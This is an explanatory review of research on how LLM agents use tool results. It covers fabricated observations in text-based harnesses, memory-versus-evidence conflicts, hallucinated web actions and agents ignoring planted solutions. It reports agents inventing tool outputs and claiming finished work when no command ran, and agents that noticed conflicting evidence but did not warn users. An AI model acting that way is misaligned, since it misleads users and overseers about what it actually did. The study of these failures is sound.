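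Simulated tools might encourage models to make up results, so Gurram ran a pilot with real ones, including a search engine and a Python interpreter. Four OpenAI models attempted the same 80 tasks with each kind of tool. They gave a confident answer without a successful tool call in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% of runs with real ones. The rate was 2.2 percentage points lower with real tools (95% confidence interval, 5.6 points lower to 1.2 points higher). This suggests that the simulation made little difference, but the pilot's rates aren't comparable with those in the table because it used other tasks, including general questions that a model might reasonably answer from memory.

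The harness made much more difference. Its prompt gave the tools' names and descriptions but not the parameters they needed, which caused many malformed calls. When Gurram supplied the parameters, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on undisturbed runs rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. The study is a preprint by one author, and all 13 models date from 2025 or earlier. The table is good evidence that this harness design can lead many models to invent results, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how often newer models, or models in other harnesses, do so.

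### What the parser should do with the extra text

A stop sequence on "Observation:" might not have prevented all 462 double outputs. It stops the model only if it writes an invented observation before the answer, and the string never appears when the model goes straight from "Action Input:" to "Final Answer:". Gurram doesn't report how many outputs fall into each case. Adding "Final Answer:" as a second stop sequence would catch the direct jump, but it would also interrupt every legitimate answer, and the harness would have to restart generation to get the rest.

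The parser therefore has to handle an action and an answer in one output, and harnesses do this differently. Suppose the model in the London example writes its call to the weather tool and then immediately answers that it is 12 °C and cloudy. Gurram's parser returns that answer to the user. So did CrewAI's, and an older conversational parser in LangChain's source code also checks for an answer before it checks for an action.

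In LangChain's source code, the current ReAct parser rejects the whole output with an error when the model produces both a final answer and an action. NVIDIA's *nat.agent.react_agent.output_parser* has the same error message. This keeps the invented weather from the user, but the tool still hasn't run. The harness has to catch the error and ask the model to try again, or the run ends. A LangChain user, reatang, reported a database agent that failed with an exception for this reason. The review of the CrewAI fix showed that careless error handling can also let the invented answer back in.

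The better solution is to run the first action and discard everything after it. In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026), a study of agents that experiment in a physics simulator, the model should write one thought, one action and one argument in each turn, and the harness runs only the first action it finds. An older LangChain parser similarly keeps only the first action when the model returns a list. According to a comment in its code, GPT models often ignore the instruction to give only one. In the London example, the harness would discard only the answer the model had no basis for, then run the weather tool and return that it is sunny.

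The harness also has to remove the discarded text from the history, or the model will read its invented weather beside the real report. The parser should run an action only if its label comes before the final answer's label, because a legitimate answer could quote an action, for example when a user asks how an agent's log works.

Gurram recommends native function calling, a stop sequence after the action, or a parser that rejects answers following an unexecuted action, and expects these to remove much of the problem. The study doesn't test the stop sequence or the stricter parser, so their effect on the rates is unknown. But in nearly all of the 469 runs, a parser that always runs the first action would have called a tool or at least returned an error message about a malformed call.

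### Does native function calling solve the problem?

With native function calling, the model does not have to produce a text label at the right moment, and developers train models to end their turn after a call. Gurram compared the two interfaces on one model, Qwen2.5-14B, which issued tool calls in 61% of runs in the text-based harness and in 93.5% under native function calling. Under native function calling, therefore, at most 6.5% of runs could contain an invented result in place of any tool call. In the text-based harness, the rule found such a result in 17.0% of runs and the judge in 26.0%.

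That is a large improvement, but the change of interface may not account for all of it. Native function calling also normally gives the model a full description of each tool's parameters, which the text-based prompt left out, and it may be closer to the format in which the model learned to use tools. Results from one model can't show how much each change contributed, or whether other models would improve as much.

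A model can still invent results in a harness that keeps tool messages separate. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of agents that diagnose faults in cloud systems, has a category for runs in which the model writes that it cannot call its tools, assumes what they would return and then treats the assumption as a fact. In the example for annotators, the model assumes that a log shows a refused connection, and in its final diagnosis it treats that log as something it has seen. Annotators check whether a real tool message corresponds to the assumed result. A stop sequence would not help, because the model can state the assumption in a thought without first writing a label that would trigger the stop.

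One developer's report, *Critical "Execution Hallucination" in Gemini API Shell-Tool Integration*, describes an agent that used Google's function calling to run shell commands and claimed to have finished tasks when no command had run. The post includes the model's explanation that it has a blind spot at the step where it triggers the tool. This is weak evidence about the cause, since the model may have made up the explanation too.

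A more systematic study, *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), examines what happens after a tool has run and failed. Its agents work in a live tool-calling loop with declared parameters. The harness forces a call on the first turn, allows more on the next two and then forbids them, so the agent can't keep calling the tool instead of answering. The tools fail in eight ways, and agents sometimes assert values that no tool returned. The harness works correctly in these runs, since the model waits and receives a real observation, but that observation doesn't contain the value the user wanted. The study also audits the prompts that nine production frameworks supply and finds that none tells the model what to do when a tool returns an error or an unusable result.

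## Search and web agents: prior beliefs against retrieved evidence

A tool can work correctly and still return text that contradicts the answer the model would have given from training alone. The agent may then keep a wrong belief despite correct evidence, or give up a correct belief because of wrong evidence. Researchers have found both errors in agents that search, and correcting one can easily make the other worse.

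### Setting memory against evidence

An ordinary benchmark score can't show whether an agent used its search results, because a correct answer may come from the results or from memory. To separate the two, researchers first ask the model the question without tools and record its answer. They then alter the retrieved text to support a different answer and ask again. The agent followed the evidence if its new answer matches the altered text, and its prior belief if it repeats the recorded answer.

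Memory and evidence can each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations.

| Memory | Evidence | Correct behaviour | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Give the answer | None, but the run doesn't show which source the agent used |
| Wrong | Right | Follow the evidence | Keeping the prior belief |
| Right | Wrong | Keep the remembered answer, check it, and tell the user about the conflict | Adopting the false evidence |
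| Wrong | Wrong | Look for better evidence or say that the answer is uncertain | Stating either answer as fact |

When a retrieved answer contradicts what an agent remembers from training, the agent can't directly tell which is wrong. It has to rely on indirect signs, such as how plausible the retrieved answer is, whether other sources agree with it, and whether the fact could have changed since training. Whichever is wrong, it is sensible for the agent to check another source and tell the user about the disagreement.

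Testing whether an agent relied on retrieved evidence requires knowing what the model would answer without tools. *DeepStress* (2026) gave search agents only false documents about the fact they needed, and the agents still answered many HotpotQA questions correctly. Their accuracy fell almost to zero on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of harder questions with a fixed collection of documents. Models that received only the question showed the same pattern, so they must have already known many of the HotpotQA answers. Some of ReAct's correct answers on HotpotQA may therefore not have depended on its searches.

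Researchers also disagree about what counts as success. *FIDES* (2026), a method for making models follow retrieved text, replaces names in passages with plausible wrong ones and counts an answer from memory as a failure. This isolates whether the model uses the passage, but a model with a perfect score would repeat every false passage it read.

### ClashEval: one passage, no search

Early studies differed widely on how often models follow a passage that contradicts their memory. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models answered from memory in 47% of cases when one name in a passage was swapped for another, while Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that models followed the passage in 96% of cases when it argued fluently for the false answer. The paper attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence. Swapping a name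 can leave a passage that doesn't quite make sense, which can make the model less likely to follow it.

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, dates, Olympic records, names and places, each paired with a document that contains the answer. To vary the quality of the evidence, the researchers altered the answers in the documents. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, shifted years by up to a century, and replaced names with slight, significant or comical variants, so that Bob Green might become Rob Greene or Blob Lawnface. The models received the document in the prompt and did no searching.

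In one example, GPT-4o was asked when Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of a US House committee. Without a document, it answered 1975. With the correct document, it gave the right answer, 1976. When the document gave the year as 1965, GPT-4o answered 1965, but when the document gave 1899 or 2053, GPT-4o went back to 1975.

Across the dataset, when only the document was right, the models kept their wrong prior belief in 4.1% to 7.4% of cases. When only the prior belief was right, they adopted the document's false answer far more often. That rate ranged from 31.3% for Claude Opus to 62.6% for GPT-3.5, with GPT-4o at 60.8%. The paper also reports half these rates for every model, apparently because it divides the same errors by the total number of both kinds of case. The higher rates match the paper's definitions.

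The models followed the document less often as its false value moved further from the truth. They also followed it less often when they had assigned a high probability to their own answer. For every ten-point rise in that probability, the rate of following the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

These rates partly reflect the instructions, since the standard prompt told the models to use the retrieved text to answer. In a separate test, GPT-4's rate fell when the prompt invited it to use its own judgement and rose when the prompt was strict. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to each prompt, the share of cases in which GPT-4o adopted the false answer fell from 58.2% to 38.3%, though it also followed correct documents slightly less often (86.8%, down from 90.3%). An agent usually sees several results and can search again, so a single-passage test may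 not predict its behaviour well.

### When the agent has already given a wrong answer

In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) study the case in the second row of the table, where the model's memory is wrong and the evidence is right. They asked four open-weight models BrowseComp-Plus questions without evidence and kept the questions each model got wrong. Then they put the model's wrong answer back into the conversation, either as something the assistant had already said or as something the user believed, and supplied evidence. Because the wrong answer came from the same model, it is plausible to that model.

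In the main experiment, the models had no search tool. They received passages of up to 3,000 words in total that contained the correct answer. The passages were the same with and without the earlier wrong answer, so any difference in accuracy must come from the conversation, apart from random variation in the models' responses. Adding "The answer is" and the wrong answer to the conversation in the assistant's voice lowered the accuracy of NVIDIA's Nemotron by 16.1 percentage points. When the user claimed to be certain of the wrong answer and asked for confirmation, Nemotron's accuracy fell by 32.9 points and that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell by 12.6. The second wording changes both the speaker and the degree of insistence, so the experiment can't show which of the two had the larger effect.

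When the user's insistence on a false belief kept gpt-oss from answering correctly, the model more often declined to answer than repeated the belief. Declining is also a failure, since the model had the evidence in its context, but a user would rather have no answer than a confident wrong one.

The models differed most when the passages were on the right topic but did not contain the answer. Nemotron gave a definite answer in 98.6% of these cases, while Google's Gemma declined to answer in 57.8%. Across all four models, 81.8% of definite answers repeated the assistant's earlier wrong answer when the assistant had stated it confidently, and 58.6% did when the assistant had called it a guess.

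Pagadala and colleagues then gave two of the models, Nemotron and Alibaba's Qwen3.5, a search tool and up to 20 rounds in which to use it. Each search returned five titles with short previews, and the agent could open any page. In some runs, the researchers put the page with the answer at the top of the first results, but the agents often didn't open it. In others, they placed the decisive passage in the context at the start. Compared with an irrelevant passage, this raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron. Even with that passage, in 19 of 51 runs Nemotron kept searching until it ran out of rounds and returned no answer.

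When each search returned 20 results instead of five, the agents found the documents with the answer 8.6 points more often, but their accuracy under a wrong hint changed by only 0.5 points (95% confidence interval, −5.0 to 6.0). *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) similarly found, in small synthetic worlds, that agents that opened contrary evidence more often did not necessarily answer more accurately.

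The runs in which the researchers inserted a page or a passage cover only 25 questions for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron, so they give only a rough measure of how the agents differ. The comparison of five results with 20 used 100 questions for each agent. All the experiments also put the belief into words, which probably makes it harder to abandon than one the model has never stated. This still resembles real use, because an early guess in an agent's thoughts stays in its context for the rest of the run.

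Something similar may happen in groups of agents. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou et al., 2026) analysed 3,211 failed debates. After agreeing too early, agents ignored a tool result in 11.6% of cases, 2.79 times the rate in comparable rounds. Ignored evidence also tended to precede early agreement, so it isn't clear which causes the other.

### When the search results are wrong

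In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (earlier titled *Agents Trust Tools Too Much*), Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested agents that search over several turns. They first asked 14 models 418 factual questions three times each without tools, and treated a question as known if the model got it right at least twice. The agents then answered the same questions with a real web search, choosing their own queries over up to ten turns. Another model rewrote the search results to support a false answer before the agents saw them.

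The false answers were of three kinds. Plausible answers were real values that had once been correct or were easy to confuse with the correct one, such as Olaf Scholz for the current German chancellor. Unrelated answers were answers to a different question, such as "11" for the chancellor. Fictitious answers were invented names or absurd numbers. The adoption rate is how often the agent's final answer contained the false answer when the search results did. The override rate is the same figure for known questions only.

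| False answer | Mean adoption rate | Mean override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Fictitious | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Unrelated | 12.6% | 6.6% |

Adopting a false value is not always a mistake, because an agent that doesn't know the answer has little choice but to use its search results. The override rate measures the error better, and for plausible answers it ranged from 21.3% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 76.4% for GPT-5.4-nano. A model judge decided whether each answer adopted the false value. In a check of 200 answers, the judge missed three of the 31 adoptions that people identified and reported no false ones, so the rates may be slightly low.

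An agent could reasonably accept the false answer when the fact might have changed. If every source on the web names a new chancellor, a sensible reader assumes that the old one has left office. The rewriting also removed the correct answer from every result, so an agent that searched again to check would find only more support for the false one. But the override rate was also above one half for facts that can't change, where this defence is weak. Before searching, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth. After searching, several named Albert II, a monkey that went into space on an earlier flight but never into orbit.

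More capable models did better but still made these errors often. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 on 90 of the questions. The models adopted plausible false answers in 48.9% to 59.3% of runs and overrode their own correct answers in 33.3% to 40.0%. The samples were small, and the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.8's override rate is 25.6% to 54.3%. Reasoning before answering also helped. The larger of two Qwen3 models had an override rate of 44.1% with extended reasoning and 66.4% without it.

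The finding also held when the agents used a second model to summarise documents or a program to run code. When these tools returned plausible false results, mean adoption was 40.1% for the summaries and 35.5% for the code, and mean override was 26.8% and 33.5%, respectively. In a test on long documents with four-choice questions, the override rate reached 91.9%, but the models answered only 40.3% of those questions correctly without the report. Some of the "known" answers there were probably lucky guesses, which a model is less likely to keep.

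*The Web Tool Trap* (Guo, Nie and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar range for older models. Browsing agents incorporated false retrieved content in 28.0% of cases with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 67.7% with Llama 3.1 70B. The measure doesn't separate out questions the model could answer from memory, so it corresponds to adoption, not override.

### Noticing the conflict and repeating the false answer

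An agent might adopt a false result because it doesn't notice anything wrong. To see how often this happens, Yang and colleagues took runs where the agent gave a plausible false answer. They used a model judge to search the reasoning for places where the agent called the result wrong, suspicious or inconsistent with something else.

The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B noted a conflict in 365 of 731 such search runs (49.9%) and mentioned the correct answer in 129, but only one of the 731 final answers warned the user. With the code tool, it noted a conflict in 312 of 355 runs and mentioned the correct value in 259, but never warned the user. The larger Qwen3 model behaved in much the same way, though it warned the user in 12 of 173 runs with the code tool.

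The judge flagged somewhat too many conflicts. Human annotators who checked search runs agreed with about 84% of the cases it flagged, and the label also covers complaints about formatting or rounding. For the GPT and Gemini models, the researchers could read only summaries of the reasoning, and often had no summaries, so the lower rates they found for GPT models don't show that those models failed to detect conflicts. But the Qwen figures are too high for inattention to be the whole explanation.

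In these runs the final answer agrees with the observation and disagrees with the thought. "Albert II" counts as supported under the earlier test because it follows from what the search returned. The agent failed by not telling the user about its reason for doubt. Across search and code runs with all kinds of false result, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted a false result contained a warning. Most of these warnings came from Meta's Muse Glimmer, which warned the user in 53.3% of the search runs where it adopted a false result, so a model can repeat a doubtful result and still be open about the doubt.

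One reason for the deference may be the role the prompt gives the tool. In the code experiment, the prompt told the agents to use the code tool. Six models adopted its false results in 40.2% of runs, but in only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output as information. The model had no tool in the user version, so the instruction alone may not explain the gap. For search, the source made little difference, with 75.4% adoption from the tool and 77.4% from the user. This may be because a model can redo a calculation without a tool but can't check a fact it is unsure of.

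### Why more trust only trades one error for the other

Suppose that in every conflict either memory or evidence is right. Let w be the share of conflicts in which the evidence is wrong, f the probability that the agent follows false evidence, and p the probability that it keeps a false belief. The agent's error rate over all conflicts is

w·f + (1 − w)·p.

A remedy that only makes an agent trust its tools more lowers p but raises f. Training a model to follow every passage, as a perfect score on the FIDES test would require, takes p to 0 and f to 1. The error rate is then w, which is low only if tools are nearly always right. Telling an agent to be sceptical raises p and lowers f. Neither approach helps the agent tell good evidence from bad, an ability that would lower both.

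ClashEval includes a correction that illustrates this trade-off. For each question, it ranks the model's confidence in its answer without the document against its other answers without documents, and its confidence in its answer with the document against its other answers with documents. If the answer without the document ranks higher, the correction uses that one. With GPT-4o, this lowers f from 61% to 21% but raises p from 4% to 17%. These figures adjust the published ones for the halving described above. The error rates below count only these two errors.

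| Share of conflicts with wrong evidence | Always follow evidence | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 7% | 17% |
| 50% | 50% | 32% | 19% |

The evidence is wrong in half of ClashEval's conflicts, so the correction looks excellent there. The correction would do more harm than good if the evidence were wrong in fewer than about a quarter of conflicts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset has unusually many false documents.

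The confidence-based correction raised accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, whereas switching to the no-document answer at random, until p was equally high, lowered it to 57.5%. The gain therefore doesn't come only from making the model more sceptical. The model's confidence helps identify which source is right, though the method works only if the developer can see the model's token probabilities.

### Remedies tested on both errors

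Yang and colleagues tested three additional prompt instructions on six models. The first was to compare tool results with the agent's own knowledge and the task's requirements. The second was to verify conflicting results by using tools again, and the third was to report conflicts and explain the basis for the answer. The table gives the mean results for search.

| Prompt | Accuracy with correct results | Adoption of plausible false results |
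|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 94.2% | 75.4% |
| Compare with own knowledge | 90.9% | 67.6% |
| Verify with more tool use | 94.2% | 70.0% |
| Report conflicts | 93.3% | 72.0% |

Telling agents to rely more on their own knowledge reduced how often they adopted false results the most, but it also made them reject some correct ones. Even if agents answered correctly every time the prompt kept them from adopting a false result, it would improve overall accuracy only where more than about 30% of searches returned false results. The lost accuracy probably comes mostly from questions that the models can't answer from memory, which are the ones they need search for.

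The instruction to verify did not reduce accuracy. It helped only slightly, but every search result in the experiment supported the same false answer, so further searches could not find the correct one. Verification might help more on the real web, where other sources are often right.

Reliability labels on the search results had little effect. Agents instructed to consider the label adopted false results at a mean rate of 70.3% when it was "Low" and 74.9% when it was "High". The researchers labeled only false results, so the experiment doesn't show whether a wrong "Low" label would make agents reject something true. Guo and colleagues reduced a Qwen2.5 model's use of false content by 12.4 points by changing its attention to different parts of a page, but they also don't report how often it then rejected accurate content.

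Further training gave mixed results. Yang and colleagues trained three models on examples that included agents successfully resisting false results. After this training, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy when results were correct fell from 94.5% to 85.6%, and its adoption of false results rose from 68.8% to 78.6%. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to favor the one that resists, reduced adoption in all three models. The largest reduction was 4.7 percentage points, for Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy also fell by 1.7 points.

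*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) tests a trained agent by editing its evidence in two ways. If an edit only rewords the evidence, the answer should stay the same, and it did in 92.21% of cases. If an edit changes or removes the relevant fact, the agent should change its answer or decline to give one. It did so in 69.36% of cases, compared with 63.78% for an agent trained with another method. In one example, the agent was asked for the birthplace of a museum's founder. After the researchers deleted the sentence that gave the birthplace, the agent replied that the evidence no longer stated it. Using both kinds of edit exposes agents that ignore their evidence as well as agents that change their answer whenever the evidence is reworded.

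### Acting on a page that isn't there

A web agent reads a page and then acts on it, for instance by clicking a button. When its expectations about how websites work conflict with what the page contains, the resulting error can be a wrong action rather than a false statement. MIRAGE-Bench (Zhang et al.) divides unfaithful actions into three categories.

- An action is unfaithful to the task instructions if it violates the goal or its limits, or relies on something that the user never asked for.
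- It is unfaithful to the interaction history if it conflicts with what has already happened, for example by repeating a completed step.
- It is unfaithful to the environment observations if it misrepresents or disregards what the agent currently sees, for example by clicking a button that doesn't exist.

In one case, an agent has to message several colleagues about their passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, it tries to open a conversation with Mark Johnson, but it gets the click command wrong, so the page still shows the conversation with Mike. The agent assumes the click worked and sends Mark's password to Mike.

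Such errors are hard to study because they may not recur when the agent repeats the task. A slightly different click early in the run can lead to a different page. Zhang and colleagues therefore freeze the run just before the error may occur. They save the instructions, the history and the current page, and give this snapshot to each model they test, which has to produce only the next action. All models then face the same decision, and nobody has to set up the website again.

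The researchers look for such decisions in six kinds of situation that had caused errors in existing benchmarks. These are questions outside the agent's task, pages that don't change as expected, impossible goals, unclear instructions, histories with repeated or mistaken actions, and distracting pop-ups. A second model judges each action using a prompt written for that kind of situation. In the password case, a faithful agent would notice that the window still shows Mike and try the click again.

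Zhang and colleagues conclude that even the best models take unfaithful actions, and that the gap between open and proprietary models is smaller than the researchers had expected. They chose the snapshots for their difficulty, so a model's score describes how it behaves in risky situations, not how often an ordinary run goes wrong. A snapshot also can't show whether the agent would have noticed its mistake one step later. And they count an action as unfaithful only if it is also wrong, which leaves out cases where an agent assumes without looking that a click worked and happens to be right.

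### Inside a model that invents a page element

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, looked for the cause of such errors inside one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose task was to navigate live websites. At each step, the prompt listed all available actions, and any action not on the list counted as hallucinated. The model hallucinated 32.6% of its 2,071 actions.

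In one run, an agent looking for a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, a used-car dealer, tries to type into a search box that is not in its list of available actions. It could have clicked the "Shop" link instead. Invented elements most often had names like "Search", "Explore" or "Find", which suggests that the model followed a usual pattern for using websites and named an element to fit it. The list of actions is an observation, so the agent seems to have acted on a prior belief instead of what it had just read.

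The researchers first tested whether they could predict the error before it happened. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the model's internal activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probe distinguished steps that would lead to a hallucinated action from the rest with an AUC of 0.80, meaning it ranked a random hallucinated case above a random valid one 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The signal became stronger once the model began to write the element's name.

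A probe can detect something that accompanies the error, such as an unusually confusing page, rather than the error itself. The researchers therefore also changed the activations along the direction the probe had found, a technique called steering. This corrected 85% of hallucinated actions and broke 7% of valid ones, so the direction does affect what the model writes. But steering lost much of its effect after a minor change in how the prompt presented the actions. If the direction represented a general tendency to invent elements, steering should have kept working, so the direction is probably tied at least partly to the prompt's format.

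To locate the cause more precisely, Aghzal and colleagues disrupted the model's representation of the action list. The probability of the word "Search" fell sharply, and restoring the original activations brought much of it back. Disrupting the task description had almost no effect. The list therefore influences the choice, but the experiment doesn't show why the model ignores a particular list. Deleting the action that the model had correctly chosen made it invent one in only 38% of cases, so a missing action alone isn't enough to cause the error.

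The researchers also could not trace the error to a few parts of the network. Earlier work had reduced hallucinations by strengthening attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and weakening feed-forward layers, which store much of what a model has learned. That would fit a conflict between what the page shows and what the model remembers. In this study, the best such adjustment fixed only 8.9% of hallucinated actions and broke 2.4% of valid ones. Amplifying a single feed-forward layer produced invalid actions, but they were gibberish rather than the believable buttons the model normally invents.

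The study supports the claim that, in this model and prompt format, something the model computes before it writes the action makes an invented element more likely, and that changing it usually prevents the error. The study doesn't establish that the model is computing an expectation about websites. The names of the invented elements fit that explanation, but a model that has trouble copying from a long list might also use common words instead. The study tested only one 7-billion-parameter model, so it can't show whether larger ones fail for the same reason. Aghzal and colleagues describe their results as a partial explanation.

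Yang and colleagues found that three models often adopted false results from a code tool, even though probes of their internal representations, applied just after the tool returned, could tell correct results from false ones almost perfectly (AUCs from 0.993 to 1.000). Steering generally reduced adoption. At a low strength, it also made Qwen3-30B more accurate when the result was false, without lowering its accuracy when the result was correct. At the highest strength, all three models lost accuracy even when the result was correct.

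Steering is worthwhile only if the web agent errs often enough without it. If the rates for the Qwen2.5 model held across all 2,071 actions, the share of invalid actions would fall from 32.6% to about 10%. For an agent that invents elements in fewer than about 8% of its steps, the same steering would break more actions than it fixed. A valid action only has to use an element that exists on the page, so it may not bring the agent any closer to the Tesla. The harness also has the list of elements and could reject an invented one without steering the model, but the agent would still have to choose another action.

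## Planted solutions: useful output that agents see and do not use

An agent can fail to use a tool result even when nothing it remembers conflicts with it. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* by leaving complete solutions where agents would come across them. The agents usually saw the solution, but they did something with it in about half of the runs at best, and almost never on one benchmark.

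### Seeing a solution and touching it

The researchers used three benchmarks. Terminal-Bench has varied tasks on a Linux command line, SWE-Bench Verified has real bug reports for software projects, and AppWorld has everyday jobs in simulated apps, such as sending messages. For the first two, the researchers saved the solution as solution.sh in the agent's working directory. For AppWorld, they added a command to the help page, described as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

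A run counts as a discovery if one of the agent's commands brings the solution file or command into its context, and as an interaction if a command refers to it by name. Each agent attempted each task n = 10 times. If c of those attempts count, the probability that at least one of k attempts drawn at random counts is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The researchers average this over all tasks. For k = 1 it reduces to c/n, the ordinary rate per run, which the table gives. The last column divides interactions by discoveries. Command A is a model from Cohere that the researchers fine-tuned on tasks like those in Terminal-Bench.

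| Benchmark | Model | Discovery | Interaction | Interaction, given discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% | 37.1% | 46% |
| Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 78.6% | 49.9% | 63% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command A | 79.7% | 50.3% | 63% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2% | 17.4% | 18% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | GLM-4.7 | 53.4% | 5.9% | 11% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Command A | 93.9% | 14.8% | 16% |
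| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| AppWorld | GLM-4.7 | 100.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| AppWorld | Command A | 90.8% | 6.3% | 7% |

Engländer and colleagues conclude that in most trials agents ignore the solutions they discover, even with the best settings. This is true of gpt-oss-120b, the model on which they compared settings, but GLM-4.7 and Command A interacted with nearly two thirds of the solutions they discovered on Terminal-Bench.

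The differences between benchmarks partly reflect the prompts. The AppWorld prompt required agents to open the help page, which explains why nearly all of them saw the solution command. The SWE-Bench prompt set out a fixed procedure of finding the relevant code, reproducing the error, editing the code and testing again. The Terminal-Bench prompt told agents to investigate every file they discovered before starting the task. gpt-oss-120b therefore also disregarded an instruction in more than half of the Terminal-Bench runs in which it saw the solution file.

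An agent can interact with a planted solution without following it. On SWE-Bench, planting the solution raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate only from 45.9% to 46.9%, although the agent interacted with the file in 17.4% of runs. If those runs would otherwise have succeeded at the usual rate, and the solution had made them all succeed, the gain would have been about nine points. Presumably the agent often looked at the file without following it, or looked at it on tasks it could solve anyway. On Terminal-Bench, where interaction was more common, success rose from 44.5% to 55.9%.

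Ignoring a planted solution is not necessarily an error. An agent that fixes the bug by itself has done its job, and all its claims may be supported. The interaction rate is useful because it shows how an agent treats relevant output it was not looking for.

### Did the agents suspect a trap?

A cautious agent might avoid a file called solution.sh because it looks like cheating or a trick. To test this explanation, the researchers took the runs in which an agent discovered the solution but never interacted with it. For each time the solution appeared, they gave a judge model the agent's reasoning and actions over the next three turns. The judge, GLM-4.7, sorted each run into one of five categories:

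- The reasoning never mentions the solution.
- It mentions the solution but makes no plan to use it.
- It rejects the solution as suspicious.
- It rejects the solution because the agent prefers its own approach.
- It plans to use the solution, but the agent never does.

The judge found no case of suspicion for either model on any benchmark. On SWE-Bench, the reasoning never mentioned the solution in 96.8% of the cases where gpt-oss-120b did not interact with it and 98.5% of those cases for GLM-4.7. The agents gave their own approach as the reason in at most 4.9% of cases on any benchmark.

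Results were more mixed on Terminal-Bench, where gpt-oss-120b didn't mention the solution in 50.0% of non-interactions and mentioned it but moved on in another 44.6%. In an AppWorld run of the second kind, the agent had to message some friends. Its thought listed all the available apps, including "solution", without singling it out. The agent then reasoned that it needed the phone app and opened that app's help page.

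GLM-4.7 judged both its own runs and those of gpt-oss-120b, but the researchers checked 50 random classifications by hand and found the judge's evidence correct in every one. Because an agent's thoughts can leave out its reasons, the effect of longer reasoning is useful additional evidence. With more time to think, gpt-oss-120b interacted more with the planted solutions, which an agent avoiding a trap should not do.

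The agents were also able to use a solution when they attended to it. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b's interaction rate rose from 37.1% to 53.3% when the harness sent a message at the moment of discovery asking the agent to consider whether anything it had observed was relevant. When the prompt told it to find and run the file, it did so in 95.0% of runs and completed 81.7% of tasks. In a further test without a solution file, the researchers put the text of the solution in the context and found that its position affected the results. The agent completed 76.3% of tasks when the text was in the user's prompt, but only 61.7% when it was in the agent's own first thought.

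### What changed the rate

Longer reasoning greatly increased interaction with the planted solutions on two benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b's interaction rate was 11.1% at the low reasoning setting, 27.9% at medium and 37.1% at high. The agent discovered more solutions, and the share of discovered solutions it interacted with also rose, from 18% to 46%. On SWE-Bench, the interaction rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. On AppWorld, it stayed near zero at every setting.

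Prompts helped less than the message at the moment of discovery, but a real harness could not send that message because it would not know which output mattered. With a basic prompt, gpt-oss-120b interacted with the planted solution in 23.1% of Terminal-Bench runs. Telling the agent to explore first raised this to 29.3%, and telling it to investigate every file raised it to 37.1%. Adding a request to compare each output with what it had expected to the instruction to explore gave 30.6%. The most effective prompt also gave the best result on the original tasks, 44.5% compared with 40.0% for the basic prompt.

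Adding a file-editing tool to the command line made gpt-oss-120b less likely to interact with the solutions it discovered. In SWE-Bench runs, the interaction rate fell from 18% to 9% with the software SWE-agent and from 18% to 11% with Terminus, a simpler harness. But the editor also raised the model's success rate on the original tasks, from 5.8% to 50.8% with SWE-agent. The researchers say that the configurations with the most interaction also perform best, which is true of their prompts but not of their tools.

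The file's name had little effect on how often agents interacted with it. On SWE-Bench, they did so in 8.4% of runs when it was named SOLUTION.sh and in 7.0% when its name indicated that it contained the solution to this specific task and should be read first. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, also had almost no effect.

To study the effect of training data, the researchers fine-tuned Command A on different sets of successful runs. On AppWorld, the model trained on AppWorld tasks succeeded more often than the one trained on the broader Terminal-Bench tasks (44.2% compared with 34.5%), but it interacted with the planted solution less often (3.7% compared with 6.3%). This difference in interaction reversed on SWE-Bench, where a model trained on similar programming tasks interacted with the planted solution more often than the one trained on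 Terminal-Bench tasks (21.5% compared with 14.8%).

Three attempts to train the agents to use unexpected information failed to make them do so more often. The researchers selected training runs with curious first turns, removed and restored files in the middle of runs, and inserted misleading turns that the agent had to recover from. They did not test any of the leading proprietary models, so it is unclear whether those models respond to planted solutions the same way.

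### Exposure and closure in a chemistry simulator

Discovery and interaction describe how an agent treats useful output that it doesn't need. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) studied results that the agent does need for its answer. Their agents answered 158 multiple-choice questions using PHREEQC, a program that simulates water chemistry. Models without the simulator answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

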